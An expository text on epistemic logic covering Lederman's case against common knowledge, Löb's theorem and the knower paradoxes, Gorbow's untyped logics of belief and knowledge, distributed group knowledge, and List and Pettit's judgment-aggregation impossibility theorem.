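*Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) argues from an example that involves no messages or clocks. Roman and Columba are on a game show, each with a button. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat, chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both press, they win $1,000 each. If only one presses, or if both press and the new mast isn't taller, whoever pressed pays $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall, and the two players can see both the boat and each other's faces.

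It seems as public as anything could be that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Roman and Columba are also ideal reasoners, and the hosts have publicly told them so and explained how accurate people's eyesight is. Many theories imply that what is public among ideal reasoners is common knowledge. If so, these three premises are common knowledge too:

- Closure: each player knows whatever follows from what that player knows, at least as far as the argument requires.
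- No known illusion: if the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it is r cm tall.
- Interpersonal ignorance: if the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3 per cent shorter to the other.

Based on similar experiments, Lederman estimates that when two objects differ in height by 3 per cent, people judge correctly which is taller only 80 per cent of the time. Any small constant percentage would do in place of 3.

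Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she would know, it would look about 282 cm tall to Roman. Since the premises are common knowledge, the chain can continue through any number of levels. After 37 steps it reaches 300 × 0.97^37, or about 97 cm. Applying the second premise once then moves the chain from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is. So Roman and Columba do not have 38th-level mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and so do not have common knowledge of it.

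The chain resembles Williamson's argument about Mr Magoo, but it doesn't depend on a margin for error. Roman may know exactly how tall the mast looks to him, and both players may satisfy the KK principle. Lederman proves that the premises are consistent with S4.2 for each player, so defending KK doesn't block the argument against common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses's new definition of common knowledge doesn't block it either, since it agrees with the old one when nobody's knowledge changes over time.

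Lederman extends the argument beyond heights. If width, curvature and colour also vary, Roman and Columba can't commonly know that the boat isn't just a piece of canvas hanging from a pole. Similar chains lead from spoken words to animal noises, and from Roman's appearance to that of a rock. Rocks know nothing, so if at some level the players can't rule out that Roman is a rock, at the next level they have no mutual knowledge of anything. Lederman admits that these extensions need demanding premises about what is public. The arguments "do not demonstrate that people never have common knowledge", but Lederman thinks they make it doubtful that people ever do.

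The third premise is the most questionable, because the chain needs it to hold at every apparent height on the way down. Suppose it were common knowledge that every mast is either 50 cm or 300 cm tall and never looks more than a tenth taller or shorter than it is. Then no mast would look 200 cm tall to anyone, and the chain would break. Lederman could reply that this information had to come from an announcement, which is subject to a similar chain of small distortions.

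That reply is weaker than the original argument because sounds halfway between a sentence and a bark are abnormal, whereas masts of every height between 100 and 300 cm are normal. On the account of knowledge as information, what people know in normal conditions rules out every abnormal world. If everyone recognises the words in all the normal worlds, it can be common knowledge that someone spoke them. A defender of that account can therefore accept Lederman's conclusion about the exact range of heights but resist it for announcements and rocks. The logician Richmond Thomason treats objections like Lederman's as a form of scepticism about knowledge, which needs a philosophical answer rather than a technical one.

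Lederman argues against common p-belief as a way out, even though people whose beliefs need only be probable can't combine premises without limit, as the preface paradox showed. He says the results that make common p-belief attractive assume that people are commonly *certain* of much else. In the single-message example, both players were certain of the payoffs and of the 1 per cent failure rate. If people can be commonly certain of such facts, they can also be commonly certain of the premises that a probabilistic version of the sailboat argument needs. If they can't, the results lose their support.

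Roman should press the button in any case. If he thinks Columba will press with probability q, pressing earns him 1000q − 100(1 − q) dollars on average, which is positive if q is above about 9 per cent. Lederman suggests that Roman knows she will press because he has often seen people do their part when it was obvious what was best for everyone. He might check that she is looking at the boat, but he needn't think about what she knows about what he knows.

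### What people do

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested the effect of public information in 2014. Participants chose between working alone for a safe profit and making hot dogs with a butcher, which paid more if the butcher also chose to work together. Some participants knew only the price of hot dogs. Others had shared knowledge, meaning that they also knew that the butcher knew the price, and some of these knew too that the butcher knew that they knew it. For the rest, the price was public. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, just under half of the participants with shared knowledge chose to work together, compared with about 90 per cent when the price was public.

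This is good evidence that people treat public information differently from information they merely know others have. It doesn't follow that the participants had infinitely many levels of knowledge. Lederman's account also predicts the difference, because people have usually seen others cooperate after events like public announcements. Lederman also cites experiments in which distracted people tended to coordinate when they shouldn't have, rather than fail to coordinate when they should have. That would be surprising if coordination required working through many levels.

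Other experiments measure how many levels people use. In an experiment published in 2015, Terri Kneeland used four-player games in which the players form a ring and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. One player has a choice that is best whatever anyone else does. The player before her can find her own best choice only by assuming that this player is rational, the one before that must assume that her neighbour makes this assumption, and so on. Kneeland estimated that 93 per cent of the subjects were rational and 71 per cent also believed that others were. She estimated that 44 per cent went at least one level further, and 22 per cent at least two.

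## Belief as provability, and the problem of self-reference

The theorems of a formal system are closed under deduction, because a proof of φ and φ → ψ can be extended by one line to prove ψ. Nobody's beliefs are closed in this way, but we can imagine an agent whose beliefs are, because she believes exactly what some formal system proves. Problems arise when this agent reasons about her own beliefs.

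Suppose the system is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Its sentences are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every sentence φ a code number, written ⌜φ⌝. One can then write a formula Prov, called a *provability predicate*, such that Prov⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ has a proof in the system. Arithmetic therefore contains sentences about what arithmetic proves, just as a person can have beliefs about her own beliefs.

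### Reasoners and proof systems

The logician Raymond Smullyan built a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided*, on this parallel. In it, Bp means either "the reasoner believes p" or "the system proves p", and the same conditions classify both reasoners and systems:

- Type 1: she believes every tautology, and whenever she believes p and p → q, she believes q.
- Type 2: she also believes that her beliefs are closed in this way, so she believes every sentence of the form (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq.
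- Type 3: she is also *normal*, meaning that whenever she believes p, she believes Bp.
- Type 4: she also believes that she is normal, so she believes every sentence of the form Bp → BBp.

Peano arithmetic is of type 4. So is a KD45 agent, whose beliefs obey distribution, necessitation and axiom 4.

Smullyan's reasoners visit an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One of them, of type 4, hopes the island's baths will cure her rheumatism. Her doctor has told her that the cure will work if she believes it will. She trusts him but has no reason to think she will ever have that belief. Then a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work."

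Let k be "the native is a knight" and C "the cure will work". She comes to believe each of the following:

1. k ↔ (Bk → C), since a native is a knight exactly when what he says is true.
2. Bk → B(Bk → C), from line 1. If she believes that he is a knight, she will believe what he said.
3. Bk → (BBk → BC), from line 2 by distribution.
4. Bk → BBk, axiom 4.
5. Bk → BC, from lines 3 and 4.
6. BC → C, which the doctor told her.
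7. Bk → C, from lines 5 and 6.
8. k, from lines 1 and 7, because line 7 is exactly what the native said.
9. Bk, from line 8, since she is normal.
10. C, from lines 7 and 9.

So she believes the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it will. Her only medical evidence is what he told her.

### Löb's theorem

Arithmetic needs no native to supply line 1. By a result called the *diagonal lemma*, for any formula about code numbers there is a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that the formula is true of that sentence's own code number. For any φ, this yields a sentence ψ such that the system proves

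ψ ↔ (Prov⌜ψ⌝ → φ).

The rest of the argument uses three conditions on the provability predicate, which the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* traces to David Hilbert, Paul Bernays and Martin Löb:

- If the system proves φ, it proves Prov⌜φ⌝. This corresponds to necessitation.
- The system proves Prov⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (Prov⌜φ⌝ → Prov⌜ψ⌝). This corresponds to distribution.
- The system proves Prov⌜φ⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜φ⌝⌝. This corresponds to axiom 4.

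Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if such a system proves Prov⌜φ⌝ → φ, then it proves φ. The proof is the list above, with ψ in place of k, φ in place of C and Prov in place of B. Line 6 becomes the theorem's assumption, and line 10 its conclusion.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it also proves φ. It therefore can't prove all conditionals of this form, which together express the soundness of its proofs. When φ is a contradiction, the conditional is equivalent to the claim that the system is consistent. Since a consistent system doesn't prove contradictions, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

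Smullyan points out that arithmetic's inability to prove its own consistency is no reason to doubt arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be no more reassuring than a stranger's claim that he never lies.

The native could instead tell a reasoner, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." If the reasoner is of type 4 and believes the rules of the island, she can't believe in her own consistency without becoming inconsistent. If she is also *stable*, meaning that she believes p whenever she believes Bp, then believing that she is inconsistent would make her inconsistent too, because she would believe that she believes a contradiction and so believe the contradiction itself. *Forever Undecided* concludes that a consistent and stable reasoner in this position can never decide whether she is consistent.

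### What goes wrong for KD45

Because of negative introspection, a KD45 agent believes "if I believe p, then p" for every p, as the frames for KD45 showed. So if there were a sentence like Löb's for every p, she would believe every p, including contradictions, which axiom D rules out.

D, axiom 4, distribution and necessitation are enough for the conflict, so giving up negative introspection would not help. By D, the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, and by necessitation she believes that she doesn't. By Löb's theorem, this belief in her own consistency leads her to believe a contradiction.

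The agent who believes exactly what arithmetic proves avoids it because she has no general confidence in her beliefs. Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if she believes "if I believe p, then p" only when she already believes p. Modesty is a strange requirement for people. Before Zoe listens to the yard, she may well think that if she comes to believe there is a hen in it, there will be one. A modest agent could think this only if she already believed there was a hen.

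### The knower paradoxes

Knowledge is in a worse position than belief. Suppose we treat "knows" like "is provable", as a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences, and write K⌜φ⌝ for "the agent knows φ". Richard Montague proved in 1963 that no consistent theory can extend Peano arithmetic with axiom T for every sentence, K⌜φ⌝ → φ, and the rule of necessitation. The proof uses a sentence δ that is equivalent to the claim that the agent doesn't know δ:

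1. δ ↔ ¬K⌜δ⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. K⌜δ⌝ → δ, an instance of T.
3. K⌜δ⌝ → ¬K⌜δ⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K⌜δ⌝, from line 3.
5. δ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K⌜δ⌝, by necessitation from line 5, which contradicts line 4.

The proof uses neither distribution nor axiom 4, so an agent can run into this contradiction without any introspection at all.

David Kaplan and Montague had published a related paradox in 1960. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) states it for a theory with no general rule of necessitation. The theory assumes that T holds, that the agent knows every instance of T, and that she knows whatever follows by arithmetic from something she knows. The sentence κ is now equivalent to K⌜¬κ⌝. If she knows ¬κ, then ¬κ is true by T. If she doesn't know ¬κ, then κ is false, so ¬κ is again true. So ¬κ follows by arithmetic from one instance of T. She knows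 that instance, so she knows ¬κ. But then κ is true, which contradicts ¬κ.

### Why operators escape

In ordinary epistemic logic, K_a is an operator that attaches to a sentence, not to a code number, so K_a φ is always longer than φ and no sentence can contain itself. That doesn't rule out a sentence equivalent to the claim that a doesn't know it, but a very small model shows that the standard logics prove no such equivalence.

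In a model with a single world linked to itself, a knows φ exactly when φ is true, so φ ↔ ¬K_a φ is false for every sentence φ. All theorems of S5 are true in this model, as are all theorems of KD45, with belief in place of knowledge. Neither logic can therefore prove this biconditional, which is line 1 of Montague's argument, for any φ. Löb's theorem, written as K_a(K_a p → p) → K_a p, also fails in the model if p is false.

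The puzzles about natives don't reintroduce the problem either. Suppose a KD45 agent believed k ↔ ¬B_a k. If she believed k, she would believe that she believes it and so infer ¬k, contradicting D. If she didn't believe k, she would believe that she doesn't and so infer k. She therefore can't believe the equivalence, and has to doubt either the rules of the island or that she heard the native correctly. In arithmetic she can't doubt the equivalence, because it is a theorem and, by necessitation, she believes every theorem.

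However, the basic language with operators cannot express "Aya knows everything that Bob told her", because this requires quantifying over sentences. A predicate makes that possible, so a single axiom can state that every agent's beliefs are closed under modus ponens. Operators are also safe only if the language is kept weak. According to *Languages with Self Reference II* (Perlis 1988), the apparent advantages of modal logic disappear once the language allows self-reference and substitution.

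### Logics designed to avoid Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that S4, S5, KD45, and Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief all "crash" because of Löb's theorem. People can think about sentences such as "If I know that this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so on this view a logic of human knowledge must contain self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem follows from such sentences together with distribution, necessitation and axiom 4, which all four logics have.

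The one-world model shows that S5 and KD45 are consistent and don't imply Löb's theorem, so this claim is wrong about the logics themselves. But adding the self-referential sentences as axioms would make both logics inconsistent, and people do talk about what they know in ways that operators can't express. So Ahrenbach is right that the standard logics need some change before they can describe such talk.

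Ahrenbach's change is to remove axiom 4, for both knowledge and belief. The two repaired systems keep distribution for both operators, T for knowledge, D for belief, the principle that knowledge implies belief, and necessitation. Each adds one axiom about what it takes to believe something:

- The first system has B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬K_a φ. Someone who believes φ does not believe that she doesn't know φ.
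- The second has B_a φ → ¬K_a ¬K_a φ. If someone believes φ, then for all she knows, she knows φ.

The first axiom is a weaker form of strong belief, the principle that whoever believes something believes that she knows it. Ahrenbach rejects strong belief because, together with the principle that knowledge implies belief, it brings back axiom 4 for belief. Even the weaker form rules out Zoe in the S5 model, who believed that there was a hen but was certain that she didn't know it. The second axiom is weaker still, and is half of Stalnaker's definition of belief.

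Both systems fail the test that Ahrenbach sets for the others. They keep T and necessitation for knowledge, which are all that Montague's proof requires once δ exists. Ahrenbach uses Kripke models to show that Löb's theorem is not derivable, but those models contain no self-referential sentences, and S5 was also consistent without such sentences. Removing axiom 4 therefore doesn't solve the problem for knowledge.

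### Self-reference without negation

Ahrenbach also suggests that anyone who adds common knowledge to a standard logic has already admitted self-reference, because common knowledge is a fixed point:

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).

C_G φ appears on both sides of its fixed-point equation, but on the right it appears only *positively*, that is, not under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional. So the Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to it, and adding C_G to S5 creates no contradiction.

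In δ ↔ ¬K_a δ, by contrast, the sentence appears under a negation. This equation has no solution in the one-world model, where δ is known exactly when it is true. Löb's sentence appears in the "if" part of its own conditional, which has the same effect when φ is false. Logics with an operator for fixed points generally allow only the positive kind, so they exclude δ. The fixed point in common knowledge is positive, so it does not raise this problem.

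### Belief in everything that a system proves

Arithmetic has no such restriction, so a theory with a knowledge predicate must deal with δ. One approach replaces the single predicate with a hierarchy, K_0, K_1, K_2, ..., whose axioms apply each predicate only to sentences whose knowledge predicates are all lower in the hierarchy. In *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, Gorbow (2025) objects that the hierarchy is hard to motivate and hinders useful self-reference, including the definition of common knowledge. Gorbow instead keeps one predicate that applies to every sentence, and begins with belief.

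The first system is called DCB, for "deductively closed belief". It extends Peano arithmetic with a predicate for "agent a believes φ" and three main axioms:

- There is at least one agent.
- If an agent believes φ and believes φ → ψ, she believes ψ.
- Every agent believes everything that DCB proves.

The third, the *reflection axiom*, refers to a system that includes it as an axiom. To show that this makes sense, Gorbow starts with the system S, which has all the other axioms. Arithmetic can express provability in S plus any one extra axiom. The diagonal lemma then yields a sentence R equivalent to "every agent believes everything that S plus R proves". Adding R to S gives DCB.

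The simplest way to satisfy these axioms is with one agent who believes exactly the theorems of DCB. Her beliefs are closed under modus ponens, as the theorems of any system are, and the reflection axiom is trivially true of her. Gorbow uses her to show that DCB is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. DCB has no axiom D, so it avoids the conflict with Löb's theorem and allows even an agent who believes everything.

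### Common belief by Löb's theorem

DCB has no axiom about common belief. Instead, the diagonal lemma supplies a predicate C for which DCB proves that φ is common belief in a group exactly when every member believes both φ and C⌜φ⌝. But there could be several such predicates, and the corresponding equation in the die example had four solutions.

Gorbow proves that in DCB they are all equivalent. Suppose that DCB proves the condition both for C and for another predicate, C′, and let U be the sentence "for every φ, C⌜φ⌝ if and only if C′⌜φ⌝". One can then argue within DCB:

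1. Assume Prov⌜U⌝, where Prov now stands for provability in DCB.
2. By the reflection axiom, every agent believes C⌜φ⌝ ↔ C′⌜φ⌝, for each φ.
3. By closure, an agent believes C⌜φ⌝ exactly when she believes C′⌜φ⌝.
4. So every member of the group believes both φ and C⌜φ⌝ exactly when every member believes both φ and C′⌜φ⌝.
5. By the conditions on C and C′, it follows that C⌜φ⌝ ↔ C′⌜φ⌝ for each φ, which is U.

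This shows that DCB proves Prov⌜U⌝ → U. By Löb's theorem, it proves U.

In the die example, one of the four solutions was the empty set, because nobody can know a contradiction. DCB doesn't prove that nobody believes a contradiction. It therefore doesn't prove that a contradiction satisfies the condition on C, so a contradiction is no longer an alternative to common belief.

The same method gives a version of the induction rule. If DCB proves that whenever θ is true, every member of the group believes both φ and θ, then it proves that whenever θ is true, φ is common belief. The modal systems had to include this rule as a separate principle.

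Gorbow also derives that common belief is closed under modus ponens and that every theorem of DCB is common belief. For the second result, let θ be "DCB proves φ". If θ is true, every agent believes φ, by reflection. DCB also proves θ, by the third condition on provability predicates, so every agent believes θ too. By induction, φ is common belief.

Gorbow concludes that DCB explains common belief in terms of what individuals believe. The definition does this, but the reflection axiom already makes the theorems of DCB common belief. Since the axiom is itself a theorem, every agent believes that every agent believes all the theorems, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Aumann's framework similarly assumed common knowledge of the partitions.

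### From every level to the fixed point

DCB can also express the endless iteration as a single sentence, "for every n, the nth level of mutual belief in φ holds", and DCB proves that the fixed point implies this sentence. To prove the converse, Gorbow adds a version of the Barcan formula as an axiom. Under this axiom, if an agent believes φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, she also believes "for every n, φ(n)".

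The proof needs this step to get from a belief about each level to a belief about all of them. The step always holds in Kripke models, but the agent with ever finer measurements couldn't make it. Gorbow mentions people who believe each instance without realising that there are no others. A reviewer of Gorbow's paper doubted that the two definitions of common belief differ in any plausible situation. Gorbow suggests that a weaker and less disputable version of the axiom may be enough to prove them equivalent.

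### Knowledge and truth

To turn belief into knowledge, one would normally add T, but Montague's proof rules that out. Gorbow's second system, KT (for "knowledge and truth"), has a separate truth predicate, True, and a *veracity* axiom:

K⌜φ⌝ → True⌜φ⌝.

KT also has necessitation for knowledge. For truth, it uses a theory that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987. In this theory, ¬φ is true exactly when φ isn't, a conjunction is true exactly when both parts are, and so on. Once the system has proved φ, it can infer True⌜φ⌝, and once it has proved True⌜φ⌝, it can infer φ. But it doesn't have True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ as an axiom for every sentence φ, because the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") would then make it inconsistent.

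Montague's argument now stops at line 2. From K⌜δ⌝ one can infer True⌜δ⌝, but not δ, because the rule from True⌜δ⌝ to δ applies only to theorems. KT proves neither K⌜δ⌝ nor ¬K⌜δ⌝. If it proved ¬K⌜δ⌝, it would prove δ, and then K⌜δ⌝ by necessitation. If it proved K⌜δ⌝, it would prove True⌜δ⌝, then δ by the rule, and then ¬K⌜δ⌝.

For many sentences, including ordinary ones about hens and dogs, KT proves that what an agent knows is true. It also proves that nobody knows both φ and ¬φ, since they can't both be true. Its knowledge predicate therefore satisfies D, distribution and necessitation for all sentences. These are the principles Ahrenbach keeps for belief by itself, so dropping axiom 4 was a reasonable repair for belief.

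Gorbow proves that KT is consistent by adapting the *revision* method that Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed for the liar paradox. One starts with a Kripke model and a provisional list, for each world, of the sentences true there. An agent knows a sentence at a world if it is on the list of every world she leaves open. In each round, one works out which sentences are true on this interpretation and uses the results as the new lists. In the one-world model, δ goes on and off the list in alternate rounds forever. But if every world has a link to itself and the first lists are suitable, any finite set of KT's axioms is true at every world from some round on. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, no proof in KT can reach a contradiction.

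However, the axioms can't all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, because the theory of truth is *ω-inconsistent*: for some property, it proves that some number has it, but also proves of 0, of 1, of 2 and of every other number that it doesn't. Smullyan compares this to a cheque payable "at some bank" in a world with infinitely many banks, all of which will refuse it. Nobody can prove the cheque bad by trying finitely many banks. Gorbow replies that the axioms used in any one proof have an ordinary model, but ω-inconsistency is still an uncomfortable property for a theory of truth.

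### Positive introspection in KT

Axiom 4 in its plain form, K⌜φ⌝ → K⌜K⌜φ⌝⌝, makes KT inconsistent:

1. Suppose K⌜δ⌝.
2. Then K⌜K⌜δ⌝⌝, by axiom 4.
3. K⌜δ⌝ is provably equivalent to ¬δ, so K⌜¬δ⌝.
4. So the agent knows both δ and ¬δ, which veracity rules out.
5. Therefore ¬K⌜δ⌝. This is equivalent to δ, so δ is a theorem.
6. By necessitation, K⌜δ⌝, which contradicts line 5.

Gorbow replaces the axiom with a weaker one, that if an agent knows that φ is true, then she knows that she knows φ. This implies plain positive introspection for many sentences, but not for δ. A corresponding version of negative introspection is also consistent with KT.

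The plain axiom also fails for a reason unrelated to paradox. Suppose s names the sentence "0 = 0", but an agent doesn't know what s names. She knows that 0 = 0, so it is true that she knows s. But she doesn't know that she knows s, because for all she knows, s names a false sentence. The weaker axiom allows this, since she doesn't know that s is true.

KT is less useful for common knowledge than DCB is for common belief, because in KT the condition on C does not determine C uniquely. KT proves that nobody knows a contradiction, so a contradiction also satisfies the condition. Gorbow therefore recommends defining common knowledge in DCB and then reasoning about it in KT.

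KT can't have its own reflection axiom either. If it proved that every agent knows everything KT proves, then by veracity it would prove that all its theorems are true, and so that it is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. By necessitation, KT proves, for each of its theorems, that every agent knows that theorem, but it can't prove the general claim that every agent knows all its theorems. It is an open question whether KT also proves, for each of its theorems, that the theorem is common knowledge.

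## Deductive closure in groups and organisations

People say that a company knew about a fault, or that a government believes it can afford a policy. Whether the beliefs of such a body are closed under deduction depends on how its members' beliefs are combined. Pooling everything the members know gives a different answer from taking a vote.

### Pooling what the members know

Suppose the purchasing department of a pump manufacturer knows that the new valves are brass (p), and the engineers know that if the valves are brass, the pumps will fail (p → q). The departments haven't spoken, so nobody knows that the pumps will fail. But q is *distributed knowledge* in the company G, written D_G q. By definition, D_G φ is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that no member of G can rule out at w. Purchasing rules out the worlds where p is false, and the engineers rule out those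 where p is true and q is false, so p and q are both true in every world that remains.

D_G has an ordinary accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that no member of the group can rule out there. It therefore obeys distribution and necessitation, so a group's distributed knowledge is closed under deduction for the same reason that a single agent's knowledge is. Like a single agent's implicit knowledge, it is a poor guide to action, since the company may well go on selling the pumps despite what its members' combined knowledge implies.

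As Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) point out in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, distributed knowledge concerns the situation before anyone shares information. You can't know the sentence "A thief has your phone, and you don't know it." But if a witness knows about the theft and you know that you don't, the sentence is distributed knowledge between you. Once the witness tells you, you both know that the sentence *was* true, but it is now false because you know about the theft.

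Pooling a group's knowledge adds no logical truths to what each member already knows. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn’t Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, imagine three computer scientists who want to prove that P ≠ NP. Two have each proved a lemma, and the third has proved that the lemmas together imply the result. But they also show that D_G φ is a theorem of their logic only if K_a φ is a theorem for each member, so the example works only if the model treats the lemmas as ordinary facts that could have been otherwise.

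### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

One would expect distributed knowledge to be exactly what follows from all the sentences the members know. Van der Hoek and colleagues found that it can be more, using a model with six worlds. Roelofsen (2005), in *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, needs only four. Here is the smaller model with a story added:

| World | Lamp | Switch |
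|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | on | up |
| x | off | up |
| y | on | down |
| z | off | down |

Agent a has seen the switch but not the lamp, so a can't tell w from x, or y from z. Agent b has seen only the wiring and knows whether "up" means "on", so b can't tell w from z, or x from y. At w, the only world that neither agent can rule out is w, so they have distributed knowledge that the lamp is on.

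Suppose the language has a sentence p for "the lamp is on" but no sentence about the switch. Swapping w with y and x with z leaves every link and every truth value of p unchanged, so the same sentences are true at w as at y, and at x as at z. At w, agent a knows the sentences that are true at both w and x, and b knows those that are true at both w and z. Since the same sentences are true at x and z, a and b know the same sentences. All of them are true at x, where the lamp is off, so p doesn't follow from what a and b know.

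If the language had a way to describe the switch, a would say that it is up, b would say that the lamp is on exactly when the switch is up, and p would follow. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that distributed knowledge follows from the members' pooled knowledge if the model is finite and every two of its worlds differ on the truth of some sentence.

Galimullin and Kuijer explain the two notions by how the group's members communicate. Members who can exchange only sentences of the language will never find out about the lamp, but they will if they can point at worlds or merge their databases. The narrower notion, which allows only sentences, seems more realistic for departments that send each other written reports. For example, an engineer may recognise a faulty pump by its sound but be unable to describe that sound in a report.

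### Sharing evidence

Both notions assume that members can contribute exactly what they know. S5 agents can do this because they always know whether they know something. But Zoe, fooled by a recording of clucking, would contribute a falsehood. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) argue in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* that the best people like Zoe can do is share all their evidence. On their account, someone believes p if she has evidence for p that is compatible with all her other evidence, and knows p if that evidence is also true.

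Their example is a murder trial. Charles killed his wife and intended to, and either the killing or the intent would make him guilty of a crime. Alice, a juror, has heard true testimony that he asked about life insurance payments days before the death, and a false alibi from a friend. Bob, the detective, has a true statement from a drunk eyewitness, and forged love letters that suggest Charles did not intend to kill her. Alice's evidence of intent is compatible with the alibi, and Bob's evidence of the killing is compatible with the letters, so each knows that Charles is guilty.

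If the two members share everything, the alibi contradicts the eyewitness and the letters contradict the testimony about insurance. Neither member then has uncontradicted evidence of guilt, so the group doesn't believe something that both members know. The group's beliefs are still closed under deduction, but they no longer include everything the members know.

Baltag and colleagues call this "a 'feature', not a 'bug'", since misleading evidence can destroy a single person's knowledge too. This defence is convincing if the people in the group can't tell good evidence from bad. But in this model a forged letter counts as much as honest testimony, whereas a real jury would try to weigh one against the other.

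### Majority belief

Most organisations don't pool all their information, and settle what they officially believe by voting. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives the example of a government whose members vote on whether it can afford a budget deficit (p), whether it should spend more on health care if it can (p → q), and whether it should spend more on health care (q). With three members, the votes might be:

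| | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member of the government is consistent, but separate majorities accept p, accept p → q and reject q, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. The government's beliefs are then not deductively closed, and if rejecting q means accepting ¬q, they are also inconsistent.

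Majority belief can fail to be deductively closed in the same way as the beliefs of the woman with the die, who believed whatever she thought more likely than not. If the members reason perfectly, anything that follows from a proposition has at least as many supporters as the proposition itself. Closure can fail only when a conclusion depends on more than one premise, because different majorities may support each premise.

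The votes can be months apart. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it simply votes again, the new decision may conflict with the two earlier ones, even if no member has changed her mind or made a mistake.

### List and Pettit's theorem

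List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more has to judge p, q, their negations, and at least one compound such as p → q or "p and q", with its negation. No voting rule then satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgements. (Judgements are complete if they include each sentence or its negation.)
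- Collective rationality: the group's judgements are always consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a sentence depends only on the members' judgements on that sentence, and in the same way for every sentence.

The second condition implies deductive closure for the sentences under consideration. A group that accepts p and p → q must accept either q or ¬q, and accepting ¬q would be inconsistent, so it must accept q.

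Here is a short proof for p → q:

1. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. If two sentences have equally many, the group accepts both or neither.
2. If the group has an even number of members, let half accept p and half accept ¬p. The group then accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.
3. If the number of members, n, is odd, let one accept p and p → q, and another accept p → q and ¬q. Let (n − 1)/2 others accept p and ¬q, and let the rest accept p → q, ¬p and q.
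4. The sentences p, p → q and ¬q then have (n + 1)/2 supporters each, so the group accepts all three or none.
5. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept ¬p and ¬(p → q), which is also inconsistent, because ¬(p → q) implies p.

With three members, step 3 gives the votes in the table.

### What premise-based voting gives up

A group can escape the theorem by giving up any one of the conditions. For example, it can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest. The government would then accept q, because majorities accept p and p → q. This *premise-based* procedure keeps the group's judgements consistent and closed under deduction, but it breaks systematicity, since the members' views on q no longer count.

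A procedure that takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion can override a unanimous vote against that conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the purchase. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so the procedure commits the company to buying the device.

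Someone also has to decide which sentences count as premises. If the government treats p and q as its premises, it accepts p, rejects q and must therefore reject p → q, although two of its three members accept that conditional. Premise-based voting therefore suits a court better than a government. In a contract case, the law makes liability depend on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it. Even so, the judges' verdict may differ from the one they would reach by voting directly on liability.

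The dilemma can also be avoided by weakening other conditions. List (2002) proves in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that it disappears if the members' judgements are suitably aligned. For example, suppose an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, for each sentence, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgements are consistent. But a group can't rely on its members' judgements to fit this pattern.

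A group could also accept only what all its members accept. This is the operator E_G again, with belief in place of knowledge, so the group's judgements are closed under deduction. But the group has no view on anything its members dispute. Requiring only a large majority doesn't guarantee closure. If seven of ten members accept p and seven accept p → q, as few as four may accept q.

### Every theorem is common knowledge

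In the standard logics of knowledge, every theorem is common knowledge in every group, although this is not obvious from the axioms. If φ is a theorem, then by necessitation each member of G knows φ, so E_G φ is a theorem too. Repeating the step gives E_G E_G φ, and so on for every level. The induction rule also gives C_G φ in a single application. Let t be any tautology. Since E_G(φ ∧ t) is a theorem, so is t → E_G(φ ∧ t). The rule then yields t → C_G φ, and C_G φ follows because t is a tautology.

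The axioms that describe the agents are themselves theorems, so in S5 it is common knowledge that everyone knows all the consequences of what they know, that nobody knows a falsehood, and that everyone knows what they do and do not know. The diners with sauce on their faces relied on some of this, since each could learn from the fact that nobody moved only because she knew that the others reasoned correctly.

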